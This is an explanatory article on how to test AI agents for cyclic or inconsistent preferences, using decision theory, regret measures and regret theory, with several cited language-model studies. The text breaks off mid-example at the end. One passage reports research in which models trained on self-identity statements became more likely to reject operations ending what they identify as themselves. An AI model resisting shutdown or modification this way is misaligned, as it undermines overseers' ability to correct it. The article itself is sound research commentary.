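# How to diagnose intransitive or inconsistent preferences in AI agents

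## What would it mean for an AI agent to have intransitive preferences?

An agent's preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Economists and decision theorists usually require this of a rational agent, because without it no ranking of the options can describe what the agent wants. Preferences are intransitive when the condition fails for some set of options. The simplest example is a cycle, in which the agent strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Researchers now ask whether learned agents have transitive preferences. These are systems whose choices come from training, such as a language model or a reinforcement-learning policy (a rule for acting that a system acquires through trial and reward).

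Suppose a company uses a language model to buy laptops, and the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. It may have preferences that no ranking can represent, or it may have no preference about laptops and just pick whichever one is listed first. Picking the first option would produce the same three answers if the questions were "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?"

It matters which explanation is right. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) point out in *Incoherent Values?* that people can trust an agent only if its choice in one situation helps them predict its choice in the next.

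### Rankings and cycles

A preference relation is the set of pairwise comparisons that an observer attributes to an agent over given options. Each comparison has the form A ≿ B, meaning that the agent likes A at least as much as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≿ B holds and B ≿ A does not. It is indifferent between them, written A ~ B, when both hold. The relation is complete if A ≿ B or B ≿ A holds for every pair of options, and it is transitive if A ≿ C holds whenever A ≿ B and B ≿ C both hold.

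If a relation over finitely many options is both complete and transitive, numbers can represent it. Give each option a score u equal to the number of options it is at least as good as, and u(A) ≥ u(B) will hold exactly when A ≿ B. A strict cycle makes this impossible:

- A ≻ B requires u(A) > u(B).
- B ≻ C requires u(B) > u(C), and therefore u(A) > u(C).
- C ≻ A requires u(C) > u(A), which contradicts the line before.

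A loop made up entirely of indifference is harmless, since giving every option the same score represents it. But if even one preference in the loop is strict, no scores can represent it. This happens when an agent has A ~ B and B ~ C but strictly prefers C to A.

Cycles can also be long. In *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, Edward retells a case from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A patient wears a device that applies electric current at settings from 0 to 1000, and he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each day someone offers him £10,000 to go up by one. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on to the top, but he would rather be at 0 than at 1000 with all the money. No single step looks odd. But if the patient either prefers one setting or is indifferent for every pair, then some three settings must already violate transitivity. If every three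 satisfied it, each setting could be given a score that was higher the more he preferred it, and a cycle would be impossible.

An agent usually comes to have cyclic preferences by caring about several things at once. Edward's survey also includes an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who is choosing among three apartments and cares about size, view and commute. The first has 40 square metres, a garden view and a 5-minute commute. The second has 70 square metres, a view of skyline, lake and woods, and a 60-minute commute. The third has 100 square metres, a view of a brick wall and a 30-minute commute. In each comparison two considerations outweigh the other, so she prefers the second to the first for its size and view, the third to the second for its size and commute, and the first to the third for its view and commute.

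The purchasing assistant could get there by the same route. Suppose the laptops rank as follows, with 1 the best.

| | Laptop A | Laptop B | Laptop C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Battery life | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Lightness | 2 | 3 | 1 |

An assistant that picks whichever laptop wins on two of the three criteria will choose A over B, B over C and C over A every time, regardless of the order in which they are presented. The cycle is real, and an observer would be wrong to attribute it to noise.

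People disagree about whether having such a cycle is a mistake. Edward reports that the mathematician Leonard Savage compared his discomfort at finding one in himself to the discomfort of holding contradictory beliefs, while Thoma defends her ordering of the apartments. A tester can establish that an agent has a cycle without taking a side. Passing a test of transitivity doesn't show that an agent wants anything good. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes checking language models against the consistency conditions of decision theory, but stresses that a model could meet all of them while pursuing a terrible objective.

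### Four faults that look alike

Three other faults often pass for cyclic preferences.

An agent may have no preference between two options because it cannot compare them. Neither A ≿ B nor B ≿ A holds, so completeness fails. This differs from indifference, and a small improvement to one option can reveal the difference. If laptop A's price drops by ten euros, an agent that was indifferent between A and B should prefer the cheaper offer, A+, to B, since it prefers A+ to A. An agent that could not weigh A's speed against B's battery life will probably still be unable to compare A+ with B. Most tests force a choice, however, and an agent that picks arbitrarily where it has no preference may choose A over B, A+ over A, and then B over A+. Ajayi and colleagues treat this pattern as the mark of intransitivity. Gaps in an agent's preferences are a milder fault than cycles, because an agent with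 gaps but no cycles can always fill them in to form a ranking.

Preferences may instead shift with the wording of the question or with the options on offer. Andrews notes that a model may answer the same formal problem differently when the words or their order change. The assistant might rank the laptops transitively under each of two wordings and show a cycle only when someone pools the answers. The options on offer can have a similar effect. In another of Edward's cases, which goes back to Bar-Hillel and Margalit, a princess must choose between two princes and decides to take whichever would win a boxing match between them. A has beaten B in all ten of their fights, B has beaten C in all ten, and C has beaten A in all ten. Her choices would form a cycle although her criterion never changes, because whether a prince meets it depends on which rival he is paired with.

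The last fault is change over time. Suppose an assistant ranks A over B over C on Monday but puts C on top on Friday. Its preferences are transitive on each day, and only a test that mixes answers from both days will find a cycle. In language models, this change can happen within a single conversation. Anthropic's research post *assistant axis* describes personas that are normally helpful and professional but sometimes "go off the rails". *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses related findings that emotional conversations moved a model's internal activity away from the region associated with its usual assistant character.

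Preferences are inconsistent if no single ranking can represent them or if they change with features that should not matter, so intransitivity is one kind of inconsistency. Changing a preference for a good reason, such as a price cut or new information about a faulty battery, is not inconsistent.

### Choices are evidence about preferences

A preference is a standing tendency to favour one option over another, whereas a choice is an event that an observer can record. A choice may not reflect a preference if the agent picks by position, like the assistant that always takes the first laptop on the list. The same can happen when the options are tied, or when the agent is following instructions or has misread the question.

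There is some evidence that language models have preferences behind their choices. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered the open-weight model Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, recorded which task it chose, and fitted a score to each task from those choices. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum over the model's internal activity, to predict the scores. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the scores at about 0.87. Adding the probe's direction to one task's internal representation and subtracting it from the other's moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 0.01 to about 0.99 across the strengths they tried. So something inside the model tracks the scores and can drive its choices. The experiment provides less evidence about cycles, because fitting one score per task assumes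 a ranking and treats choices that disagree with it as error.

Ajayi and colleagues raise a broader version of this worry. Philosophers have long argued that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of stated preferences. The harder test is whether the same values carry over to new comparisons.

Learned agents often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so it makes sense to measure a choice probability, the chance that the agent picks one option over another when asked repeatedly. Relying on a single answer to each question can make an agent look cyclic by chance. If an agent tosses a fair coin for each of the three laptop pairs, two of the eight equally likely patterns of answers are cycles, so it will look cyclic a quarter of the time. Transitivity also needs restating for probabilities, and weak and strong stochastic transitivity are two ways of doing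 so.

Even the choice probability depends on what the tester varies. Ajayi and colleagues ran 20 trials for each pair, ten in each order of presentation, with the model's temperature at zero. Temperature controls how much randomness there is in a model's output. At zero, a model mostly gives its most likely answer, so repeating a trial in the same order probably adds little. Such a design is best at detecting the effect of order. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, also balanced the order of the options but drew 64 answers per scenario at a temperature of 0.7, which captures much more of the model's own randomness. The two designs could give different choice probabilities for the same model and question.

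### Which choices have to agree?

Two people who rank laptops differently are not inconsistent, because preferences can only be inconsistent with each other if they belong to the same agent. What counts as one agent is rarely in doubt for humans, but it is unclear for language models. The agent could be, for example, the weights (the numbers set by training), the weights together with a particular prompt, or the weights in an assigned role.

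The literature has not settled which entity, if any, an AI agent's preferences would belong to. Marks and colleagues compare a language model to an author, and the Assistant that users talk with to a character in the author's story. They distinguish both from the deployed product. They think it sensible to ascribe preferences to the character, but leave open whether there is also some source of agency outside it. Beckmann and Butlin, in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), ask which entity, if any, a language model's mental states would belong to. Their strongest candidates are the virtual instance, which is the model as it takes part in a single conversation, whatever hardware it runs on, and two others that give the persona a role.

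Asking the model what counts as itself will not settle the matter either. Hao and Ho trained five open-weight models on plain statements about what "I" refers to, with no preferences or value judgments in the training text. Before this training, fewer than 1% of the models' answers identified an exact copy of the current deployment as the model itself. Afterward, the figure was 70% for models that had learned to identify with their weights and 0% for those that had learned to identify with the running process. Each version also became more likely to reject an operation that would end whatever it had learned to call itself, by an average of 8 to 52 percentage points depending on the version. A model's account of what it is therefore depends on its training, and that account can alter the preferences being tested.

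So the tester has to decide what counts as the agent. If it is the weights, then every answer the model gives, under any prompt and in any character, has to fit one ranking, which is too much to ask. Gilg and colleagues gave the same weights an "evil" persona and found that its scores for tasks correlated negatively with those of the default Assistant (r = −0.146). Pooling the two personas' answers would produce many contradictions that neither has on its own. Pooling can even produce a cycle from transitive rankings. Suppose one role chooses laptops for speed, another for battery life and a third for lightness, and their rankings are the rows of the table above. Each ranking is transitive, but if the majority decides each pair, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with personas in place of voters.

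Defining the agent as the weights plus one exact prompt is the opposite mistake. Each rewording would then create a new agent, so no effect of wording could count as an inconsistency, and the definition would rule out one of the four faults.

The most workable unit to test for consistency is a model's weights in an assigned role. Andrews recommends fixing a role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within it, since it is unclear that answers given in different roles ought to agree. He also recommends wording the same problem in several ways and counting any violations, so choices within a role have to agree across paraphrases. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses roles similarly. Its 24 persona prompts specify how much weight to give to one's own payoff, other people's payoffs, inequality and the environment, and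 the study compares these intended priorities with the ones it infers from the model's choices. For the purchasing assistant, the role might be "buy laptops for the sales team". Its choices in that role may differ from those it makes for the video editors, but they should not depend on whether the request says "laptop" or "notebook computer".

Once an agent is marked off in this way, two patterns in its behaviour might be signs of inconsistent preferences. The first is persistent regret, where the agent keeps ending up with one thing when it would rather have had another. "Regret" has other senses too, such as a learning algorithm's total shortfall against a benchmark. The second pattern is cyclic choice, as with the three laptops. A seller could exploit it with a money pump, a series of trades that the assistant accepts one by one and that leaves it with the laptop it started with and less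 of the company's money.

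## Does persistent regret show that preferences are inconsistent?

Usually it does not. "Regret" can mean several different things, and only one of them has a direct connection to cycles. Suppose the purchasing assistant has just bought laptop A. It might regret the purchase in four ways:

- Regret by its own preferences: it chose A while preferring C, which was also available.
- Hindsight regret: A turned out to have a faulty battery, and C would have been better.
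- Cumulative regret: over a year of purchases, it has earned less reward than it would have by sticking to one supplier.
- Stated regret: it writes "I should have bought C."

### Why a cycle leaves every choice regretted

When an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A chooses from all three, it always passes up something it would rather have. It prefers C if it takes A, A if it takes B, and B if it takes C. When there are only two options, it can always take the one it prefers, choosing A from {A, B}, B from {B, C} and C from {A, C}.

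The reverse also holds for any finite menu. Suppose that for every option on the menu, the agent prefers another one on it. If we start at any option and keep moving to one the agent prefers, we must eventually return to an option we have already visited, because the menu is finite. The options visited along that loop form a strict cycle. So if the agent would regret *whichever* option it picked, its preferences must contain a cycle. Regret about one particular choice proves much less, since the agent may have made a mistake, or an instruction to buy the cheapest laptop may have overridden its preference.

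A cycle can also exist without causing any regret. If the shop adds a laptop D that the assistant prefers to A, B and C, the assistant will take D and have nothing to regret, even though its preferences among the other three still form a cycle.

Some philosophers describe cyclic preferences as a problem of justification. In *Irrationality and Indecision*, Sandmann (2023) imagines a student called Sophie who prefers physics to philosophy, philosophy to political science, and political science to physics. She will choose a major only once, so nobody can exploit her through repeated trades. But she wants to justify her choice to herself, and her standard is modest: she must not prefer another available subject to the one she chooses. None of the three meets it. Sandmann calls this a justificatory impasse. Sophie might escape it by discovering that she likes mathematics best, or by realising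 that a philosophy degree includes classes on quantum theory. In that case, she was only provisionally undecided. If nothing she tries resolves the cycle, and she won't lower her standard, she is "solidly undecided".

Hesitation would not be enough to diagnose a cycle, because an indifferent agent may hesitate too. Sandmann points out that an indifferent agent can justify choosing any of its options, while an agent with a strict cycle at the top of its preferences can justify none.

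The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has proposed regret as a sign of a related condition, which he calls quasi-cyclical preferences. Someone has them if they prefer one outcome to another but reverse the preference when the same two outcomes are described differently, even though they know the outcomes haven't changed. His example is Macbeth, who prefers fulfilling his duty to Duncan to murdering the king, but also prefers bravely taking the throne to backing away from his resolution. Macbeth's remorse after the murder would be a sign that he still has both preferences.

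Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, replies that remorse has other explanations. Macbeth may have changed his mind after the murder, or he may have had conflicting wishes that never amounted to conflicting preferences. Dohrn also holds that if someone deliberately does one thing rather than another, they do not prefer the other. On that view, killing Duncan shows that Macbeth did not at the time prefer to spare him.

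The reply seems right about remorse, but with a learned agent, a tester can rule out a change in preferences after the purchase by testing fresh copies of the assistant that have not bought anything. If those copies rank A above C under one wording and C above A under another, the wording is responsible.

### Offering a swap

The proof suggests a test, which is to offer the agent a swap after every choice. An accepted swap shows only that the agent would now rather have something else. To find out whether it would have regretted any choice, the tester should give it each laptop in turn, each time in a fresh conversation, and offer each of the other two in exchange. That makes six offers. Different agents would accept different ones:

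| Agent | Holding A, accepts | Holding B, accepts | Holding C, accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks A over B over C | neither | A | A and B |
| Prefers A to B, B to C and C to A | C | A | B |
| Keeps whatever it has | neither | neither | neither |
| Takes whatever anyone offers | B and C | A and C | A and B |

The last two rows are there because a language model might refuse every swap out of caution, or accept every swap because it treats the offer as a hint that it chose badly. Offering to exchange a laptop for an identical one would help reveal either habit.

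Six offers are also less likely than three forced choices to make a random agent look cyclic. An agent that tosses a fair coin for each offer has 64 equally likely patterns of answers, and only two of them match a cycle, one for each direction. So it will look cyclic in one test out of 32 on average, rather than one in four. Repeating the offers reduces the risk further.

A quicker version of the test lets the agent keep swapping. If it ranks the three laptops strictly and follows its ranking, it must stop after at most two swaps, because each swap gets it a laptop it ranks higher. An agent with a strict cycle may never stop. An indifferent agent may never stop either if swaps are free. If it always moves to the previous laptop on the list when it has no preference (wrapping around from A to C), its choices will exactly match the cyclic row of the table. Charging a small fee for each swap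 would stop indifferent agents from swapping, but it would also turn the test into a money pump.

Persistent regret is evidence of inconsistent preferences when, whichever option the agent holds, it reliably gives that option up for another. The options and their descriptions must stay the same throughout, and the agent must not learn anything new about the options between offers.

### When the agent says it regrets its choice

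Language models often express regret for reasons that have little to do with what they will do next, which is a problem for the simpler method of asking the agent whether it regrets its choice.

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with apologies in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Two copies of the same model learned how a previous round had ended. Each then decided whether to apologise and gave a reason, such as remorse or repairing trust. After seeing each other's decisions, they chose whether to cooperate in the next round. The experiments produced 8,640 game records from four models: Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

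Claude apologised even after both players had cooperated. Mistral apologised after the other player had exploited it, but went on defecting even when the other player cooperated. In a second experiment, an apologising model could also take on some of the other player's penalty. When one player had defected against a cooperator, apologies from GPT-5.5 and Gemini that included this compensation led to mutual cooperation, but those from Claude and Mistral did not.

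The researchers had dictated the previous round, so the models were apologising for moves they had never made. An apology is also somewhat different from a statement of regret. Both points make it hard to read the apologies as reports of a preference the model had acted against. Ufeoshi and colleagues also caution against treating a mismatch between a model's stated reason and its next move as evidence of deception.

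Models' more general descriptions of themselves have a mixed record of predicting their behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), direct self-reports barely predicted how models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.04. The correlation was higher, at 0.22, when models were asked to compare two situations. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) includes a simpler check of whether models that call themselves verbose write more words. The correlation was 0.12, with a confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.47.

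But in *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated their motivation for individual tasks. In separate sessions, they chose between pairs of tasks and carried out their choice. The larger the gap between a model's ratings of two tasks, the more likely it was to choose the one it had rated higher. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher on average than the other.

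The results may differ because the questions in the motivation study were about specific tasks the model was about to choose between, while those in the other studies were about general tendencies, some of them unflattering. If so, "I would rather have had laptop C" deserves more attention than "I often regret my decisions". The tester should still follow it up by offering laptop C.

### A consistent agent regrets losing bets

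A sincere and accurate statement of regret may reflect only bad luck. Suppose an agent ranks options by the money it expects to make, and someone offers it a bet on a fair coin that pays €12 on heads and loses €10 on tails. The bet is worth €1 on average and refusing is worth nothing, so the agent accepts. Half the time the coin lands on tails, and the agent is €10 worse off than if it had refused.

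If the agent takes the same bet 100 times, it will have hindsight regret about 50 times. Refusing would not help, because the agent would then miss out on €12 about half the time. Its average regret is €5 per bet if it accepts and €6 if it refuses. If the stakes were an even €10, the bet would be fair and the average would be €5 either way. The agent cannot avoid regret altogether unless it can predict the coin.

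Yet this agent's preferences are transitive, since it gives every option a single score. Before the toss it preferred taking the bet to refusing it, and afterwards it prefers €0 to a loss of €10. These preferences are between different pairs of options, so they cannot contradict each other. Hindsight regret might matter indirectly, because an agent that anticipates regret and tries to avoid it can develop cyclic preferences, as regret theory predicts.

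### Regret as a running total

In machine learning, regret is a total that builds up over many rounds. In round t the agent takes an action a_t and receives a reward u_t(a_t). After T rounds, its cumulative regret is

R_T = max_a Σ u_t(a) − Σ u_t(a_t),

where both sums run from t = 1 to T. The first part is what the agent would have earned by playing the single best action in every round, and the second is what it did earn. Researchers call a learner "no-regret" if this total grows more slowly than T even in the worst case. The name is a little misleading, since such a learner can go on losing reward forever as long as its average loss per round shrinks to zero.

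Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers, which succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and it always pulls the worse one. Its expected regret against the better lever is 0.1 successes per round, or 0.1T after T rounds, which comes to 100 successes after 1,000 rounds. The formula compares the agent with whichever lever did better in the actual run, so the expected figure is slightly higher. An agent that divides its first 200 rounds equally between the levers and then pulls only the better one loses about 10 successes in those rounds and none afterwards.

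The stuck agent's regret grows without limit, but its choices are consistent. It picks the same lever every time, and any ranking that puts that lever first explains all of its choices. Cumulative regret measures how far an agent falls short under a reward function that someone else supplied, so interpreting it requires knowing why the agent falls short.

An agent whose regret keeps growing may simply be learning badly. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) gives the example of LinUCB, an algorithm that assumes rewards depend linearly on the features of each option. Its regret grew linearly in an environment where they did not. The environment may also keep changing. If two levers take turns paying out and the agent always pulls the one that has just paid, it earns nothing, whereas sticking with either lever would pay half the time. Its regret then grows by half a payout per round, although its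 rule would work well if the levers switched less often.

The remaining possibility is that the agent has a different goal. A company might have told it to keep testing the worse lever, or its training might have given it a preference for something the reward function leaves out. The regret then measures how much reward the agent missed, but the agent wasn't pursuing that reward.

### How language models have scored

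In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured cumulative regret in language models. In each round, they gave a model the full history of losses for two actions, on a scale from 0 to 10, and asked for the probability that it would take each action next. They did not tell it to minimise regret. The losses were either random or followed a trend, and the main runs lasted 25 rounds.

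They used two tests for whether regret was growing more slowly than the number of rounds. One checked whether the average regret per round tended to fall. The other fitted a line to the logarithm of regret against the logarithm of time, where a slope below 1 indicates slower-than-linear growth. The slopes were:

| Model | Random (uniform) | Random (Gaussian) | Linear trend | Sine wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
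| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 did well, sometimes better than standard no-regret algorithms. The evidence for the other models is weaker, since a slope of 0.97 over 25 rounds is hard to tell from 1. For Mixtral, the other test also found a significant decline in only one of the four settings. Over 500 rounds, GPT-4o, given a summary instead of the full history, had slopes of 0.85 and 0.86 on random losses, compared with 0.60 and 0.64 for one of the standard algorithms. In repeated games between models, GPT-4's slope was 0.63 with two players, 0.69 with three and 0.80 with four.

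Park and colleagues then looked for loss sequences on which the models would fail. GPT-4 noticed and predicted a simple alternating pattern, but both it and GPT-4 Turbo failed on a noisy version in which the better action still alternated while its loss kept shrinking. Their slopes were 1.96 and 2.0, so even their regret per round was growing. They also failed when the experimenters waited for the model's answer and then gave a loss of 10 to whichever action it favoured and 0 to the other. Under this rule, an agent that always commits fully to one action loses 10 every round, while the better fixed action loses at most 5 on average.

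These failures don't point to cyclic preferences. A model could always prefer smaller losses and still do badly because it mispredicted the next loss or because its opponent could see its move. Small models that Park and colleagues trained specifically to reduce regret had slopes between 0.03 and 0.75 on the same two sequences, which also suggests a problem with learning, although the test for falling average regret did not confirm the improvement. On the easier sequences, a simple rule reproduced GPT-4's regret well. The rule adds random noise to each action's total past losses and picks the action with the lowest result. Because it gives each action a single score, it can produce noisy choices that lead to regret without cyclic preferences.

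All these models are now old, and the researchers said they did not aim to settle whether language models are no-regret learners. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (Park and Ozdaglar, 2026) states that regret minimisation and exploration remain unsolved for current models, but the tests it cites date from 2024 and 2025, so they are a poor guide to how the models of late 2026 would perform.

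### Agents that are still learning

It is also unclear what to compare an agent with if it never stops learning. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. Each step spent staying in state 1 gives a reward of 1, staying in state 2 gives 2, and switching between them gives −10. Each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. An agent that stays in state 2 forever gets a total of 4, and one that stays in state 1 gets 2. If an agent ends up in state 1 through exploration, returning to state 2 would give it −10 + ½ × 4 = −8, so it should stay in state 1. It will always fall short of the policy that was best from the start, even though it is making the best choice it now has and nothing is wrong with its preferences.

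Elelimy and colleagues therefore propose a measure called deviation regret. At each point the agent actually reaches, it compares the reward the agent can expect from there with what it could expect if its policy were changed in some systematic way, then averages the differences. They tested the idea on a simulated swimmer that learned continuously, without resets, using PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They ran it for 50 million steps with each of ten random seeds. Every run learned for a while and then failed, and all had stopped learning by about 20 million steps. After the failures, a policy saved earlier in the agent's training would almost always have earned more.

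The researchers assume from the start that the agent's goal meets the conditions needed for a reward function to represent it, which rules out cyclic preferences. Within that framework, positive deviation regret can only be a failure to act well, even if the swimmer could be described as having abandoned a policy it preferred. They also warn against using the measure to rank agents, since different agents reach different situations, so a higher score would not make one agent less consistent than another.

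Learning also makes it harder to work out what an agent prefers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many genres of film before discovering that they like thrillers. Suppose they watch eight comedies and two thrillers, then two comedies and eight thrillers. Pooling all twenty choices makes them look indifferent between the two genres, though they were not indifferent at either stage.

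An observer who sees a learner's actions but not its rewards, and knows only that the learner is no-regret, can find its best action. Guessing that the most recent action is the best works almost as well as the learner itself does. But the observer cannot recover the rest of the learner's ranking. For example, a learner that always plays the same action has no regret if that action is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0, or if every action is equally good, and the observer cannot tell from its behaviour which is true.

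An observer can learn more if the learner keeps choosing inferior actions some of the time, and does so less often the worse it thinks they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study learners that pick each action with probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is the action's estimated reward and β sets how strongly reward affects choice. The observer can then infer rewards from how often the learner picks each action. If β is 1 and the learner picks thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, the reward for thrillers is about ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1 higher than for comedies. Early choices distort the observer's estimate, but its average error shrinks towards zero if the learner's own estimates improve fast enough. This method cannot reveal a cycle of preferences, though, because it gives each action a single number.

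### Low regret can hide a cycle

An agent that always takes the same action may have cyclic preferences among all the others, and its regret will never reveal them. Agents that use more of their options can also have low regret while making systematic mistakes. Suppose that in odd rounds only B pays 1 and in even rounds only C does. An agent plays A in odd rounds and C in even ones. It earns half the possible reward, which is as much as any fixed action would, so its cumulative regret is zero. Yet it would have earned twice as much by playing B whenever it played A. Park and Ozdaglar study a stricter measure, swap regret, that does catch this mistake, because it asks how much the agent would have gained by consistently replacing one action with another. (It compares rewards in hindsight, and does not involve offering the agent a swap.)

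Low regret does tell an observer something about how an agent represents the world. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that an agent with low average regret on a suitable range of prediction tasks must have internal states that track what those tasks test. But the result says nothing about distinctions the tasks never test, and it is weak where options are nearly equal. When an agent chooses between two options with success probabilities u_L and u_R, its regret as a share of the best possible result is

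w × |u_L − u_R| / max(u_L, u_R),

where w is the probability that it picks the worse one. If the options are close, it can pick the worse one every time at almost no cost.

That allows a complete cycle of choices. For example, an agent might choose among three software tools that finish a job 52%, 51% and 50% of the time. It always chooses the 52% tool over the 51% tool, the 51% tool over the 50% tool, and the 50% tool over the 52% tool. Only the last choice is a mistake, and it reduces the success rate by about 3.8%, from 52% to 50%. The agent's average regret over the three comparisons is about 1.3%, which most evaluations would count as excellent performance. The six swap offers would still reveal the cycle, because the agent would always trade whichever tool it held for one of the others.

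## How does regret theory produce cyclic choices?

An agent can also anticipate regret before it chooses. If it expects to compare its result with what the other option would have brought, it may pick whichever option avoids the worst comparison. In 1982, David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden built regret theory on this idea. The theory shows how a deterministic rule can produce cyclic choices.

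### The rule

The theory applies to gambles whose results depend on which of several states of the world comes about. Gamble X pays x_s in state s, gamble Y pays y_s, and the state has probability p(s). A function ψ(x, y) measures how the agent feels about getting x when the other choice would have brought y. The agent chooses X over Y when

Σ p(s) ψ(x_s, y_s) > 0,

where the sum runs over all the states. As Bikhchandani and Segal (2021) set it out in *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large*, ψ(x, y) rises with x, falls with y, and satisfies ψ(x, y) = −ψ(y, x). This last property, skew-symmetry, means that the pleasure of getting €5 instead of €3 is as large as the regret of getting €3 instead of €5. It also makes ψ(x, x) zero, so a state in which both gambles pay the same has no effect on the choice.

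An expected-utility maximiser gives each outcome a utility u(x) and picks the gamble with the highest expected utility. It follows regret theory's rule with ψ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), because the sum then equals the expected utility of X minus that of Y. A gamble's expected utility is the same whatever it is compared with, so this agent cannot have cyclic preferences.

Regret theorists often make a different assumption about ψ, called regret aversion. For any amounts x > y > z,

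ψ(x, z) > ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z).

One large difference counts for more than the two smaller differences that add up to it. A simple example is the signed square, where ψ is the square of the difference, with a minus sign if the agent got the smaller amount. Getting €3 instead of €1 then counts as 4, while getting €3 instead of €2 and getting €2 instead of €1 count as 1 each.

### Three gambles with the same prizes

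Suppose three states are equally likely, and three gambles pay these amounts in euros:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Every gamble offers a one-in-three chance of each prize. An expected-utility maximiser is therefore indifferent between them, whatever its utility function. An agent that uses the signed square is not:

- B against A gives (1 + 1 − 4)/3 = −2/3, so it chooses A.
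- C against B gives (1 − 4 + 1)/3 = −2/3, so it chooses B.
- A against C gives (−4 + 1 + 1)/3 = −2/3, so it chooses C.

The agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A because, in each comparison, being €2 ahead in one state outweighs being €1 behind in each of the other two.

Every regret-averse agent has this cycle, with or without squaring. Comparing B with A always gives [ψ(2, 1) + ψ(3, 2) − ψ(3, 1)]/3, which is negative under regret aversion, and the other two comparisons contain the same three terms in a different order.

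Most sets of gambles are less decisive. Bikhchandani and Segal describe one that Loomes, Starmer and Sugden used in an experiment, in which a significant number of people chose in a cycle:

| | State 1 (30%) | State 2 (30%) | State 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Middling | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Safe | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An agent that squares the differences in money ranks the risky gamble first, the middling one second and the safe one last, with no cycle. A cycle can appear if the agent also values extra money less the more it has. Suppose the utilities of 0, 4, 8 and 18 are 0, 1, 1.7 and 3, and the agent squares differences in utility. It now prefers risky to safe (by 0.50), safe to middling (by 0.11) and middling to risky (by 0.36). No regret-averse agent can show the opposite cycle, because the totals for these three comparisons always add up to more than zero. But a regret-averse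 agent may show no cycle on such gambles, so finding none is only weak evidence against regret aversion. The gambles with permuted prizes are a better test.

This cycle would also explain preference reversal, in which someone chooses the safer of two bets but puts a higher price on the riskier one. The person prefers the risky bet to a sure amount between the two prices, and prefers that amount to the safer bet, yet chooses the safer bet over the risky one. Psychologists often explain this by saying that people think differently when they set a price than when they choose. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1989) point out in *Preference Reversal* that regret theory offers another explanation, in which people act on consistent preferences that are not transitive.

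### What the direction of a cycle reveals

Another simple rule is to choose whichever gamble is more likely to pay more. On the permuted gambles, B pays more than A in states 1 and 2, C pays more than B in states 1 and 3, and A pays more than C in states 2 and 3. An agent with this rule chooses B over A, C over B and A over C, which is a cycle in the opposite direction to the regret-averse one.

The two rules correspond to different values of k in a function ψ that raises the size of the difference to the power k and keeps its sign. Comparing B against A then gives (2 − 2^k)/3.

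| Power k | B against A | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (signed square) | −0.67 | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| 1 (plain difference) | 0 | indifferent |
| ½ (signed square root) | +0.20 | B over A, C over B, A over C |
| 0 (count who wins) | +0.33 | B over A, C over B, A over C |

Regret theory requires ψ to rise with the size of the prize, but at k = 0 ψ stays the same because the agent ignores how much it wins by. The direction of the cycle shows whether the agent gives a large difference more or less weight than the combined weight of the smaller differences that add up to it. It doesn't distinguish an agent that only counts wins from one that gives larger differences more weight, but still less than the combined weight of their parts.

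The direction of the cycle also depends on whether the gambles are over gains or losses. If the agent pays the amounts in the table instead of receiving them, every difference changes sign and both rules produce the opposite choices. A regret-averse agent facing losses then makes the same choices as a win-counting agent facing gains. *Non-transitive Preferences over Gains and Losses* (Loomes and Taylor, 1992) tested this prediction on people. A tester who pools gains and losses may find cycles in both directions and mistake them for noise.

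Cycles of probable winners can arise even when the gambles share no states. The mathematicians Steinhaus and Trybula described this paradox in 1959, and Butler and Pogrebna (2018) illustrate it in *Predictably intransitive preferences* with three independent investment portfolios:

- K pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise.
- L pays $3 million for certain.
- M pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise.

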